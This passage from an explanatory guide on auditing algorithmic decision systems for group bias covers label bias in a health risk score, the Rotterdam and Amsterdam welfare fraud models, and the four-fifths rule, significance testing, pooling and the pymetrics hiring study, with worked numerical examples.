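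The comparison with health, however, showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of risk, where patients qualified for the programme automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Measurements such as blood pressure and blood sugar showed the same pattern.

In symbols, if *R* is the score and *Y* is the outcome of interest, the test is whether

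E[*Y* | *R*, Black] = E[*Y* | *R*, White],

meaning that patients with the same score have the same average outcome whatever their race. This was roughly true when *Y* was cost and false when *Y* was health.

The discrepancy arose because care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had less surgery and specialist care, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest possible reasons for the lower spending, including doctors' attitudes, distrust of the health system, and barriers such as transport and work. Whatever the cause, a model that correctly predicted lower spending on Black patients would underestimate how much care they needed.

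To see how this affected selection, the researchers simulated a list based on need. They compared a White patient above the cut-off with a Black patient below it and, if the White patient was healthier, swapped them. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Predicting need instead of cost had a smaller effect than people often suggest when they describe the 46.5% as its result. The researchers tested this separately by training three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. The first two columns of figures show what share of the hospital's total costs and chronic conditions the riskiest 3% of patients accounted for.

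| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all chronic conditions | Black share of the riskiest 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model is best at predicting outcomes close to the label it was trained on, so a developer who judged the models by how well they predicted cost would have chosen the one that selected the fewest Black patients.

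Doctors made many of the enrolment decisions themselves but did little to correct the bias. Among the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from each band of scores.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

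Obermeyer and colleagues call cost a reasonable choice of label, since the programmes are partly meant to save money and an actuarial society had used cost to judge the accuracy of ten such tools. Counting chronic conditions also has weaknesses, because people who see doctors less often may get fewer diagnoses. Black patients at this hospital made fewer outpatient visits, so the count may have understated the gap in health.

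The choice of label therefore depends on the programme's purpose, which can't be determined from the data. In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) describe the health model as "competently predicting the wrong thing". They want auditors to identify who chose the objective, what alternatives were considered and why the label represents the underlying goal. Auditors can ask these questions without access to any data.

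The same problem can arise wherever the recorded outcome depends on how institutions treat people. Arrests reflect where police patrol as well as who commits crimes, and a supervisor's rating may reflect prejudice as well as the employee's work.

### Who assigned the label

When people assign labels by judgement, the auditor should ask for the instructions they were given and check whether they applied them consistently. One way is to have two experienced staff members independently relabel a sample of old cases without seeing the original labels. If they agree on 95% of cases from one group and 75% from another, the labels for the second group are less reliable. Agreement doesn't prove the labels are right, though, because both people may share a prejudice.

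The label's definition also matters. Rotterdam's fraud label covered both accidental and deliberate rule-breaking. If people with weak Dutch make more mistakes on forms, a model trained on that label could rate them as likely fraudsters without evidence of dishonesty.

Labels can also depend on things that nobody recorded. Galdon Clavell and colleagues describe a recruiter who considers applicants' clothing and gives women more credit than men for dressing smartly. The data include the recruiter's decisions but not what applicants wore. A model trained on this data may use proxies for sex to reproduce the pattern, and an auditor who looked only at the inputs would not know why.

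An auditor who can't relabel cases can look for indirect signs of labelling errors. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) train a simple model on the data and measure how often it ranks a person with a favourable label above one without. Random mistakes in one group's labels make its members harder to rank, so a large difference between groups is a warning sign. But it may only mean that the inputs are less informative about one group. The method could also miss a case like the health algorithm, where the bills were accurate but measured the wrong thing.

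### Uneven inspection and missing entries

Fraud records depend on who gets inspected. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each have a 10% fraud rate. A city inspects 20% of group A and 40% of group B at random, catches every fraud among those inspected, and records everyone else as clean.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who commit fraud | 100 | 100 |
| People inspected | 200 | 400 |
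| Frauds found | 20 | 40 |
| Fraud rate in the records | 2% | 4% |
| Fraud rate among people inspected | 10% | 10% |

The rate in the records is the true rate multiplied by the share of people inspected. A model trained on these records, with inputs that reveal group membership, will rate group B as twice as risky. Testing the model on more records of the same kind would appear to confirm this. If the city then used the scores to inspect group B even more often, the records would become even more misleading (a feedback loop, discussed again under connected systems).

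The auditor can correct the rates by counting only the people the city inspected, as in the last row. This works because the inspections were random within each group. If inspectors had chosen people who looked suspicious, the rates among those inspected would be unreliable too. The same problem affects tests of whether decisions are correct.

Missing entries can also disadvantage a group. In Rotterdam, people with weak Dutch were less likely to have comments from caseworkers in fields such as "attitude". Lighthouse Reports tested the model with a profile of a migrant worker and found that leaving out these comments slightly raised the risk score. The auditor should calculate how often each field is empty for each group, then check whether the system treats an empty field as unknown or as a meaningful answer.

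Some fields contain values that nobody can interpret. Rotterdam's data used numerical codes for 265 languages. Many recipients had the code 0, and the city admitted that it did not know what this meant. People with that code were overrepresented among those with high scores.

### Checking the data used for decisions

A model trained on good data can still make bad decisions if it later receives wrong inputs. To check for this, the auditor draws a random sample of recent cases and compares each value with the original document or register. For example, an applicant's payslip might show €1,900 a month while the system received €19,000. The error rate for each group matters more than the overall rate. If 1% of citizens' records and 8% of migrants' records have the wrong address, an overall rate of 2% would hide the difference.

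The auditor also needs to check whether the people the system now assesses resemble those in its training data. A change over time is called drift. Galdon Clavell and colleagues compare the training data, the data from live use, and reference data on the population, for example from a national statistics office. Live data often don't record protected attributes, so the auditor may have to compare the other inputs instead.

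Comparing averages can miss changes in combinations of inputs. Galdon Clavell and colleagues therefore train a second model, as in the test for proxies, but to tell training records from live ones. If it does much better than guessing, the two sets differ, and the inputs it relies on most show where the differences lie.

A difference isn't necessarily harmful, since it may involve an input that barely affects the score. The test can also miss important changes. Suppose a city stops requiring welfare recipients to report small gifts. Applicants' bank statements may still look the same, but payments from relatives no longer indicate a breach. To detect this, the auditor needs recent cases with new labels.

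### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested its training data unusually thoroughly when it built Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. Caseworkers normally make that choice, and more than half of the resulting investigations find nothing wrong. The city hoped the model would flag fewer people and find more errors. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 inputs including assets and previous benefit claims. It left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes.

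The label recorded whether an application was "investigation worthy". The city conceded that this was open to interpretation, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model had wrongly flagged 13.7% of all applicants with Dutch citizenship and 17.7% of all other applicants. It wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones, and men 14% more often than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that, unlike the model, they were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch citizens and women.

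To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data, so that some past cases counted for more than others. For a simplified example, suppose that the data contain 1,000 people with Western nationalities, 400 of whom have the label "investigation worthy", and 1,000 with non-Western nationalities, 600 of whom do. If nationality and the label were unrelated, each group would have 500. The developer therefore assigns these weights:

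| | Labelled worthy | Labelled not worthy |
|---|---|---|
| Western nationality | 500 / 400 = 1.25 | 500 / 600 = 0.83 |
| Non-Western nationality | 500 / 600 = 0.83 | 500 / 400 = 1.25 |

After weighting, the label is equally common in both groups, so the model gains less from inputs that only reveal nationality. Weighting does not change the labels. Amsterdam raised and lowered the weights of the same four categories.

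When the city repeated its test, the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities had almost disappeared. But the city had not tried to correct the other gaps. Men were still more likely than women to be wrongly targeted, and the disadvantage for full-time parents, which the city had not tested for, had grown. Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser to the city, had objected that reweighting by one characteristic could leave bias against people with a combination of characteristics, such as migrant women.

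In 2023 the city ran a live pilot with nearly 1,600 applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. Its bias had also reversed, and it now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch citizens more often than non-citizens. In November the city ended the project and went back to relying on caseworkers, even though it had evidence that they were biased too.

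The cut-off for the score was probably too low, because more than half the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. Lighthouse Reports notes that raising the cut-off could have reduced the number of people flagged. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The applicants may have changed, or the reweighting may have worked only on the earlier cases. Staff used a subjective standard to decide which flags were wrong, so their judgements may also have changed.

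Chance could also have contributed to the gap. Suppose the pilot included 800 women and 800 men, and the model wrongly flagged 16.5% of the women and 13.5% of the men, making the women's rate 22% higher. Even if the model treated both sexes alike, a gap at least that large would occur about 9% of the time.

### What the data can reveal about the model

Flaws in training data do not always produce a biased model. Ceccon and colleagues tested this by damaging good datasets. In some tests they removed every member of a disadvantaged group from the training data, and in others they changed 20% of the group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones. They tested the models on undamaged data and compared how often people in each group who merited the favourable result received it. The table shows the gap between groups, in percentage points, for five of their eight comparisons.

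| Prediction and groups | Original data | Group removed | 20% of labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, men and women | 8 | 21 | 21 |
| High income, married and unmarried people | 36 | 29 | 43 |
| No reoffending, White and Black defendants | 17 | 16 | 21 |
| Employment, White people and others | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Disease on chest X-rays, men and women | 1 | 6 | 9 |

Removing the group widened the gap by a statistically significant amount in only two of the eight comparisons, while changing the labels did so in four. In six comparisons, the gap was smaller when the group was left out than when it was included with damaged labels, although most of these differences were within the normal variation between runs. Adding more people from a neglected group may therefore do little good if their labels are unreliable.

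Proxies explain much of the variation. If the other inputs reveal who belongs to a group, the model can learn the errors in that group's labels and apply them only to its members. The errors affect everyone's predictions when the inputs reveal little about membership. In the employment and reoffending data, where proxies were weakest, even changing all of the group's favourable labels did not significantly widen the gap.

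These results do not show that Rotterdam's model was unbiased, though. Ceccon and colleagues did not give their models the protected attribute, whereas Rotterdam's model used age directly and had only 52 examples of people under 27. Also, "undamaged" means only that the researchers had not altered the test data, whose original labels may already have been biased.

Balancing the data does not guarantee a fair model. Suppose a lender trains a model on 500 people who repaid and 500 who defaulted from each of two groups. If the people who repaid in group B have lower incomes than those in group A, a model that relies on income may still reject more good borrowers from group B. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (2024) sets out mathematical conditions under which balancing is sufficient. Roughly, among people with the same outcome, the inputs that the protected attribute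 does not influence must also be unrelated to it. In this example, income would have to be unrelated to group membership both among people who repaid and among people who defaulted.

A mathematical guarantee of fairness may apply only to past cases. *FairBalance* (2021) proves that, for certain kinds of model, giving favourable and unfavourable labels equal total weight within every group removes one measure of the gap in error rates on the training data. This would not protect a city whose applicants had changed since the data was collected. Auditors have to test the model whether or not they find a flaw in the data, though a flaw gives them a reason to test for a particular bias.

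### When the auditor cannot inspect the training data

Auditors can answer some questions from good documentation without seeing the data. It should record where the cases came from, what period they cover, who assigned the labels and under what instructions, what each code means and which groups have incomplete data. Ceccon and colleagues note that most documentation schemes are descriptive and propose adding measurements of each group's representation, possible label bias and the strength of proxies.

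The auditor should check the date of any claim in these documents. *Researchworthiness*, Amsterdam's public Algorithm Register entry for Smart Check, states that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. The claim was still there after an update in September 2025, nearly two years after the city abandoned the model over the pilot's results.

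If a vendor or deployer won't release its data, it may agree to run the auditor's calculations itself. Amsterdam did this for Lighthouse Reports because privacy law prevented it from sharing individual records. It returned totals for eight demographic characteristics from the training data, the first trial and the live pilot. Lighthouse Reports had to trust these figures, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

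An auditor may still be able to do a study like the one of the health algorithm if the vendor refuses to share its training data. The deployer usually has the scores and may have records of what happened to people afterwards. With these and data on group membership, the auditor can check whether people from different groups with the same score have the same needs. Knowing the label, which is what the model was trained to predict, helps to explain any difference, and the vendor can disclose it without sharing any records.

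An auditor with no records from either organisation has to invent or collect test cases, which may not resemble the people the system judges. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2025), in *P2NIA*, call the resulting error population bias. They took a model trained on Californians to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, and measured the gap between men and women in its results using data on people from other states. The choice of state distorted the measured gap, even though the model was the same.

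The training text of a large language model is far too long to read, even when the vendor shares it. An auditor could use a random sample of 10,000 documents to estimate the share written in English to within about one percentage point, but the sample would probably miss rare material. If one document in 100,000 contained a particular slur, a collection of a billion documents would include 10,000 with the slur, yet the sample would have about a 90% chance of containing none.

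Most of that text also has no label such as "good employee" for the auditor to question, since the model learned mainly by predicting the next piece of text. When a deployer uses such a model to sort job applications, the auditor can instead examine the deployer's instructions to the model, any past decisions supplied as examples, and the application data. For instance, an instruction to favour candidates who resemble previous successful hires would raise the same questions about who made those earlier decisions and by what standard.

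## Comparing outcomes between groups

An auditor who can't inspect the training data can still compare how often each group gets the favourable decision. The comparison requires only each person's outcome and group, so it works for any system, whatever its decision factors.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

A group's selection rate is the share of its members who receive the favourable decision. If a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 220 of 500 from group B, the selection rates are 60% and 44%.

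Subtracting one group's selection rate from the other's gives a gap of 16 percentage points. Computer scientists call a gap of zero "demographic parity". *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses this measure for large language models because it depends only on the system's outputs. Dividing a group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate gives the impact ratio, which for group B is 0.44 / 0.60 = 0.73.

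The US four-fifths rule, written for employment decisions, uses the ratio. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate below four-fifths (80%) of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, a disadvantage large enough to call for scrutiny. If the lender's approvals were job offers, group B's rate would fall below that threshold.

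The ratio of selection rates can mislead when selection is very rare or very common. If an employer hires 2% of group A and 1% of group B, the ratio is only 0.5, although the rates differ by one percentage point. If a lender approves 98% of group A and 96% of group B, the ratio is 0.98, which is close to parity, but members of group B are twice as likely to be refused. An auditor should report the selection rates as well as the ratio.

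The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, and it may not last much longer. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, concluded in June that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects alone and push employers to make decisions by race. The Department of Labor's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* removed the copy of the Guidelines that applied to federal contractors on 26 October. The Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, have also moved to withdraw the Guidelines, but both withdrawals were still awaiting government review in early December, according to the official list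 *Executive Order Review Search Results*.

The opinion does not amend Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination, or end private and state-law claims (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, 2026). Auditors can still use 0.8 as a rule of thumb, but it has never been more than that, and a ratio of 0.79 is hardly different from one of 0.81.

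### Chance and sample size

Even a system that treats two groups alike will usually select them at slightly different rates, just as two people tossing coins rarely get the same number of heads. The two-sample z-test compares the gap with the gap that chance would typically produce. For selection rates *s*₁ and *s*₂ among *n*₁ and *n*₂ people,

*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)],

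where *p* is the selection rate for both groups together.

In the lending example, *p* is 820 / 1,500, or about 0.547. The denominator is 0.027, so chance would typically produce a gap of about 2.7 percentage points. The actual gap is 16 points, which gives a *z* of about 5.9. The usual threshold is 1.96, because chance alone would produce a value at least that far from zero only about 5% of the time. Chance would produce a value as extreme as 5.9 less than once in 100 million tries.

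If the lender had only a tenth as many applicants and approved 60 of 100 from group A and 22 of 50 from group B, the selection rates and the ratio of 0.73 would be the same, but *z* would fall to about 1.9, just below the threshold. With about 170 applicants instead of 150 and the same rates, *z* would have exceeded the threshold.

A result below the threshold does not show that the lender treats the groups equally. The 95% confidence interval, a range of gaps reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 33 points in group A's favour to 1 point in group B's favour. A small employer could have a serious problem for years without any single hiring round producing a significant result. (With only a handful of selections, the z-test itself becomes unreliable, and auditors use exact tests instead.)

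In very large samples, by contrast, even a small gap can be statistically significant. If a system selects 50% of 100,000 people in one group and 49% of 100,000 in another, *z* is about 4.5, although the ratio is 0.98. The gap is probably real, but few people would call it serious. Auditors therefore often require both a ratio below 0.8 and a *z* of at least 1.96 before they report adverse impact.

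### How pooling hides a gap

An auditor can get a larger sample by pooling decisions from several jobs, but pooling can make gaps disappear. Suppose 100 people from each group apply for each of two jobs:

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 50 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 0.71 for group A |
| Job 2 | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.71 for group B |
| Both jobs | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 1.00 |

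The gap is significant in each job, with a *z* of 2.9, but the pooled figures show no gap. A member of group A who wanted job 1 was still at a disadvantage.

Pooling can also create a gap that exists in neither job. Suppose an employer accepts 80% of applicants from each group for job 1 and 20% for job 2. If 80 members of group A apply for job 1 and 20 for job 2, 68 of the 100 succeed. If 20 members of group B apply for job 1 and 80 for job 2, only 32 succeed. The ratio of group B's pooled success rate to group A's is 0.47 because more members of group B applied for the job that was harder to get.

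The auditor should calculate rates separately for each position and, if the vendor changed the model or the cut-off during the period, for each version. This means making more comparisons, each with fewer people.

### Testing many positions at once

An auditor who tests 100 positions where everyone is treated equally should expect about five significant gaps by chance. Using the impact ratio makes false positives more likely, because the auditor chooses the comparison group after seeing which one did best. With four equally large groups and no real difference between them, the gap between the highest and lowest rates would pass the 1.96 threshold about 20% of the time.

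The Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false alarms among the positions the auditor flags. It uses each position's p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a threshold of 5% times its rank, divided by the number of tests. The auditor then finds the largest p-value that does not exceed its threshold and flags that position and every one ranked before it.

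For example, suppose that among ten positions the five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.030 and 0.040. All five would pass an ordinary 5% test. The corrected limits are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025, so only the first three positions remain significant.

### The pymetrics study

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) showed how much pooling can matter in practice. The researchers obtained records of 4.2 million job applications that the vendor pymetrics had screened between December 2018 and December 2022. About 3.4 million people had applied for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could not edit or veto the research.

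Applicants played 12 or 16 online games that were supposed to measure traits such as risk-taking, altruism and processing speed. For each position, pymetrics used game results to train a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in that role, chosen by the employer, from random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score from 0 to 1. The researchers counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation. They treated everyone else as rejected, because positions attracted an average of 2,404 applications and employers were unlikely to read them all. By this measure, the models recommended about 58% of applicants for the average position.

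The pooled results raised no concerns under the four-fifths rule, and researchers at pymetrics had earlier reached the same conclusion. Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, leaving out those where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. They counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and *z* was at least 1.96.

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Pooled impact ratio | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | After correction for multiple tests |
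|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |

For Black applicants, the correction reduced the number of positions flagged for gaps from 136 to 82. For Hispanic applicants, it removed nearly all the flagged positions, so most of those gaps could have been due to chance. The researchers used the corrected figures for their main results, but noted that the uncorrected ones may matter just as much in enforcement, since the EEOC can choose which employers to investigate.

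The 82 positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants, and 31% of Black applicants applied for at least one of them. If the models had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have advanced. The equivalent figure for Asian applicants was higher, at 29,320, because many more of them used the platform.

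Even pooling only similar jobs hid much of the adverse impact. Across computing and mathematical positions, the impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold, but 15 of the 48 positions showed adverse impact before correction.

The games contained no names or addresses, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before using it. Outside researchers funded by pymetrics had inspected seven of the models and confirmed that their training included a limit on adverse impact. Applicants may have differed from the people on whom pymetrics had tested the models, which could explain the gaps, but the study does not establish the cause.

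Missing data makes the scale of the problem uncertain. About 60% of applicants had no race on record, partly because some employers did not let pymetrics ask. Bommasani and colleagues did not try to infer the missing values. They expect their totals to be too low, since they could not count affected people who had not stated their race and had to leave out many positions. That is reasonable, but the measured gap at a given position could be too large or too small if the people who stated their race differed from those who did not.

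The study has other limits:

- It covers one vendor whose game-based method may not resemble software that reads CVs.
- The researchers did not know how good the applicants were or how well the models predicted performance.
- They did not know whom the employers eventually hired. Some employers also divided the scores into more than two categories.
- They applied a US standard to applicants from many countries. Only 16% had the United States recorded as their country, and 54% had no country on record.

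The researchers also had no record of how human recruiters would have screened the same people. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary for general readers, claims that such tools "increase racial bias". The study found bias in the tools' results but could not show that the tools had increased it.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors measure adverse impact for each position. Official guidance on New York City's audit law (covered under governance controls) appears to let vendors pool data from several employers.

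### Rejection from every position

Because each applicant had a unique ID, Bommasani and colleagues could also count how many people the models rejected for every position they applied for. This happened to 10% of those who applied for four positions and 4% of those who applied for ten.

Some people will be rejected everywhere by chance, even if employers decide independently. If four positions each have a 42% rejection rate and the decisions are unrelated, about 3% of people who apply to all four will be rejected from all of them (0.42⁴). The researchers calculated a more exact baseline from each position's rejection rate. The actual share of people rejected everywhere was higher than this baseline for every number of applications.

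They then ran the same analysis on an earlier experiment, in which other researchers sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US employers. In that experiment, the share of applicants rejected everywhere matched the baseline. The comparison is imperfect because the experiment covered only entry-level jobs and measured whether employers contacted the applicant. But it suggests that relying on one vendor linked the decisions in the pymetrics data. Pymetrics reused each person's game results for 330 days, and 42 of its models were used for positions at more than one employer.

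To see whether applying more widely would help, the researchers had pymetrics run 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But people do not apply for every job, so the researchers also simulated applications only to positions connected by shared applicants. A person had to apply for 25 positions to bring the chance of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

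This harm differs from adverse impact. The people rejected everywhere might come equally from every protected group, in which case comparing selection rates would not reveal the harm. Without information on applicants' abilities, the researchers also could not tell how many of the rejected people would have done the jobs well.

### Small and overlapping groups

Separate comparisons by sex and by ethnicity can miss a disadvantage that affects only a combination of the two. Suppose 50 people in each of four groups apply for a job:

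| | Men selected | Women selected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnic group A | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 50 of 100 |
| Ethnic group B | 20 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 50 of 100 |
| Total | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 100 of 200 |

Men and women have the same selection rate, and so do the two ethnic groups. But women in group A and men in group B have an impact ratio of 0.67 compared with men in group A and women in group B.

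Groups defined by a combination of characteristics quickly become very small. Two sexes, five ethnic groups, four age bands and two categories for disability make 80 combinations. An employer with 2,000 applicants would have an average of 25 people in each, and a single decision would change a group's selection rate by four percentage points. If the employer selected about half of all applicants, the gap between two such groups would have to reach about 28 points to be statistically significant. The auditor would also need to correct for running dozens of tests, which would make the required gap even larger.

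An auditor can combine several years of decisions for the same position if the model did not change, or decide in advance to test only a few combinations of characteristics, chosen because of complaints or flaws in the training data. For other combinations, publishing the counts and confidence intervals is better than reporting that the audit found no bias, because an audit with only 12 disabled women among the applicants, for example, provides very little evidence about how the system treats them.

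### Comparing similarly qualified people

A lender may object that group B has a lower approval rate because its applicants have lower incomes. The auditor can check this by comparing the groups' approval rates among applicants with similar incomes, which is called controlling for income. To control for many variables, auditors usually use a statistical model instead of separate tables.

Controlling for qualifications can reveal bias as well as explain a gap. Recall the employer whose reputation for rejecting women meant that mostly strong women applied. Its figures might look like this:

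| | Men selected | Women selected |
|---|---|---|
| Strong applicants | 40 of 50 (80%) | 48 of 80 (60%) |
| Average applicants | 10 of 50 (20%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| All applicants | 50 of 100 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |

The overall selection rates are equal, but women do worse than men with similar qualifications.

Controlling for qualifications can hide bias if the measure of qualifications is itself biased. Suppose a company has 100 men and 100 women who do equally good work, but their managers give a high rating to 60 of the men and only 30 of the women. A promotion system then picks 80% of people with high ratings and 20% of the rest, regardless of sex. It promotes 56 men and 38 women, an impact ratio of 0.68. Men and women with the same rating have the same chance of promotion, so an auditor who controlled for ratings would correctly calculate that there was no gap, but would miss the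 discrimination in the ratings.

If a model does not receive sex as an input and always gives the same output for the same inputs, a man and a woman with identical inputs get identical decisions. An auditor who controlled for every input would therefore find no gap between men and women, even if several inputs were strong proxies for sex.

An auditor needs a reason for each variable they control for. The relevant questions are whether the organisation or its staff produced the variable, as with managers' ratings, whether it measures something the job or loan requires, and whether independent evidence, such as sales figures, shows that it means the same thing for both groups. Auditors cannot settle these questions from the data alone, and reasonable auditors may disagree. The safest course is to publish the gap between groups with and without each disputed control, so that readers can see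 how much the control changes it.

### Reaching an estimate with fewer queries

An auditor without records of past decisions can submit test cases and count the results. This may take many queries, which can be a problem if the vendor charges for each one or limits their number. To estimate the difference between two groups' selection rates to within two percentage points with 95% confidence, the auditor needs about 4,800 cases from each group when the rates are near 50%. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases.

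Auditors can reduce the sample they need by choosing how many cases to draw from each group. If group B makes up 5% of applicants, a purely random sample would need about 50,500 people to match the precision of a sample of about 9,600 split equally between the two groups. The estimate stays valid as long as the cases are a random sample within each group, because the auditor calculates each group's rate separately.

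Newer methods use the answers received so far to choose the next query. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) begin with a small sample and train two stand-in models that roughly reproduce the answers. One has the largest gap between groups that still fits those answers, and the other has the smallest. The true gap should lie between the two. The auditor then submits the cases on which the stand-ins disagree most, since those answers will rule out the most possibilities, and repeats the process until the range is narrow enough.

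The researchers first tried this on a hate-speech filter they had deliberately made biased. It took 144 queries on average to bring the error below 0.02, compared with 5,956 when they sampled fixed proportions at random. With GPT-4.1-mini, an older OpenAI model they asked to identify people's occupations from biographies, it took 340 queries instead of 1,748.

These savings in queries do not carry over directly to selection rates, because Hartmann and colleagues measured how much better the system ranked cases from one group than from the other, which requires knowing the correct answers. The gap for GPT-4.1-mini was only about 0.02 to 0.045, so an error of 0.02 could be as large as the gap. When they accepted an error of 0.05, their advantage shrank, with their method needing 148 queries and sampling fixed proportions needing 212. The range between the stand-ins is also trustworthy only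 if the stand-ins can imitate the real system reasonably well.

*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) presents a method for finding the largest gap in selection rates between any two of several groups. The method learns to compare members of different groups instead of reconstructing the whole model, and it indicates which kinds of case have the widest gap. The auditor still needs a pool of cases that resembles the real applicants, to avoid the population bias described earlier.

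### What an outcome gap does not show

A gap in outcomes between groups is not enough to establish what caused it. In 1989 the US Supreme Court considered a case against Wards Cove, an Alaskan salmon company whose cannery workers were mostly non-white and whose better jobs went mostly to white people. According to the Office of Legal Counsel, the Court held that these figures were not enough, and that the workers had to identify the specific employment practices responsible. The difference might have come from who applied, for instance.

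This is a demanding requirement when nobody knows a system's decision factors. Title VII does allow a claimant to treat a whole decision process as one practice after showing that its elements cannot be separated for analysis. Even so, an auditor can often narrow down the cause by measuring selection rates at each stage:

| Stage | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Met the minimum requirements | 800 | 800 |
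| Recommended by the model | 400 (50%) | 240 (30%) |
| Hired after an interview | 100 (25%) | 60 (25%) |

Here the whole gap arises when the model scores people. In the Dutch student grant case, the same approach showed that much of the disparity arose later, when staff chose whom to check. Auditors who know the stage at which a gap arises still don't know which decision factor within that stage is responsible.

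A gap also does not show whether the organisation had a good enough reason for the practice behind it. The 1971 case that established disparate-impact claims concerned Duke Power, which required a high school education or a pass on an intelligence test. Black applicants met these requirements less often, and the company lost because neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job well. The Office of Legal Counsel now argues that employers need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and that claimants must produce an equally effective alternative with less impact. Under that reading, many gaps that auditors find would be lawful.

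An organisation that finds a gap between groups cannot always lawfully fix it by changing the results. The city of New Haven discarded the scores from a promotion exam for firefighters after white candidates did better than others. The Supreme Court ruled that this was itself racial discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that using the scores would have made it liable.

Selection rates also don't measure whether individual decisions were right. Suppose 100 people from each group apply for a loan, and 50 in each would repay it. A lender approves the 50 people in group A who would repay, but picks 50 people from group B at random. The impact ratio is 1, but the lender refuses about 25 people in group B who would have repaid, and none in group A.

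## Testing whether decisions are correct for each group

To check whether a system refuses the wrong people in one group, an auditor compares its decisions with the correct answers, called ground truth, and counts the wrong decisions for each group separately. The ground truth for a loan is whether the borrower repaid, and for a benefit claim it is whether the claim contained a mistake.

A single accuracy figure is not enough because it can hide a high error rate in a small group. Suppose a system decides correctly for 92% of people in a majority that makes up 95% of the population, and for 70% of everyone else. Its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 92% + 0.05 × 70% = 90.9%. The minority's error rate is 30%, nearly four times the majority's 8%, but it lowers overall accuracy by only about one percentage point.

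### Error rates, precision and calibration

Accuracy also combines two kinds of mistake that affect people very differently. Suppose a benefits agency uses a system to flag claims for investigation, and later learns which of 1,000 claims contained a mistake:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim contained a mistake | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Claim was correct | 90 | 810 | 900 |

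The auditor can calculate three rates from these figures:

- The false positive rate is the share of people with correct claims whom the system flagged: 90 / 900 = 10%.
- The false negative rate is the share of people with mistaken claims whom it missed: 40 / 100 = 40%. The other 60% is the true positive rate.
- Precision is the share of flagged people whose claims did contain a mistake: 60 / 150 = 40%.

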